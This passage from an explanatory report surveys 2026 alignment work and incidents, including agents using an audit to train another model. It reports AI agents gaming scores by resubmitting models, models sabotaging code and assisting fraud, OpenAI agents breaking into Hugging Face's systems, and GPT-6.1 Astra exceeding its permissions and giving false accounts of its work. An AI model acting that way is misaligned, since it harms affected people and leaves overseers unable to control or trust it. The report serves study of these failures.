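In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and produced a model that scored 65% for alignment in an audit of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is probably inflated, because Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose among its attempts.

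The result covers faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues point out that without a test for a fault, an agent has no score to improve. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

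*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new faults in leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as autonomous agents.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some training for two weeks, partly to strengthen its alignment training and raise the standard a model has to meet. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation for its GPT-6 Astra model that can block a model even from internal use.

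In September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI wanted the model to stop giving up on difficult tasks, but had to weigh greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described this trade-off. Persistence is good when an assistant has permission to continue, but training that rewards finishing the task also makes the assistant more likely to persist when it should stop and ask, unless the training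 rewards stopping too.

The published accounts describe only what GPT-6.1 Astra did, so they don't show whether it would have recognised its conduct as wrong. If it would have, its training had failed to connect that judgement to its actions. If it would not have, training it on its own judgements would have done little to help.
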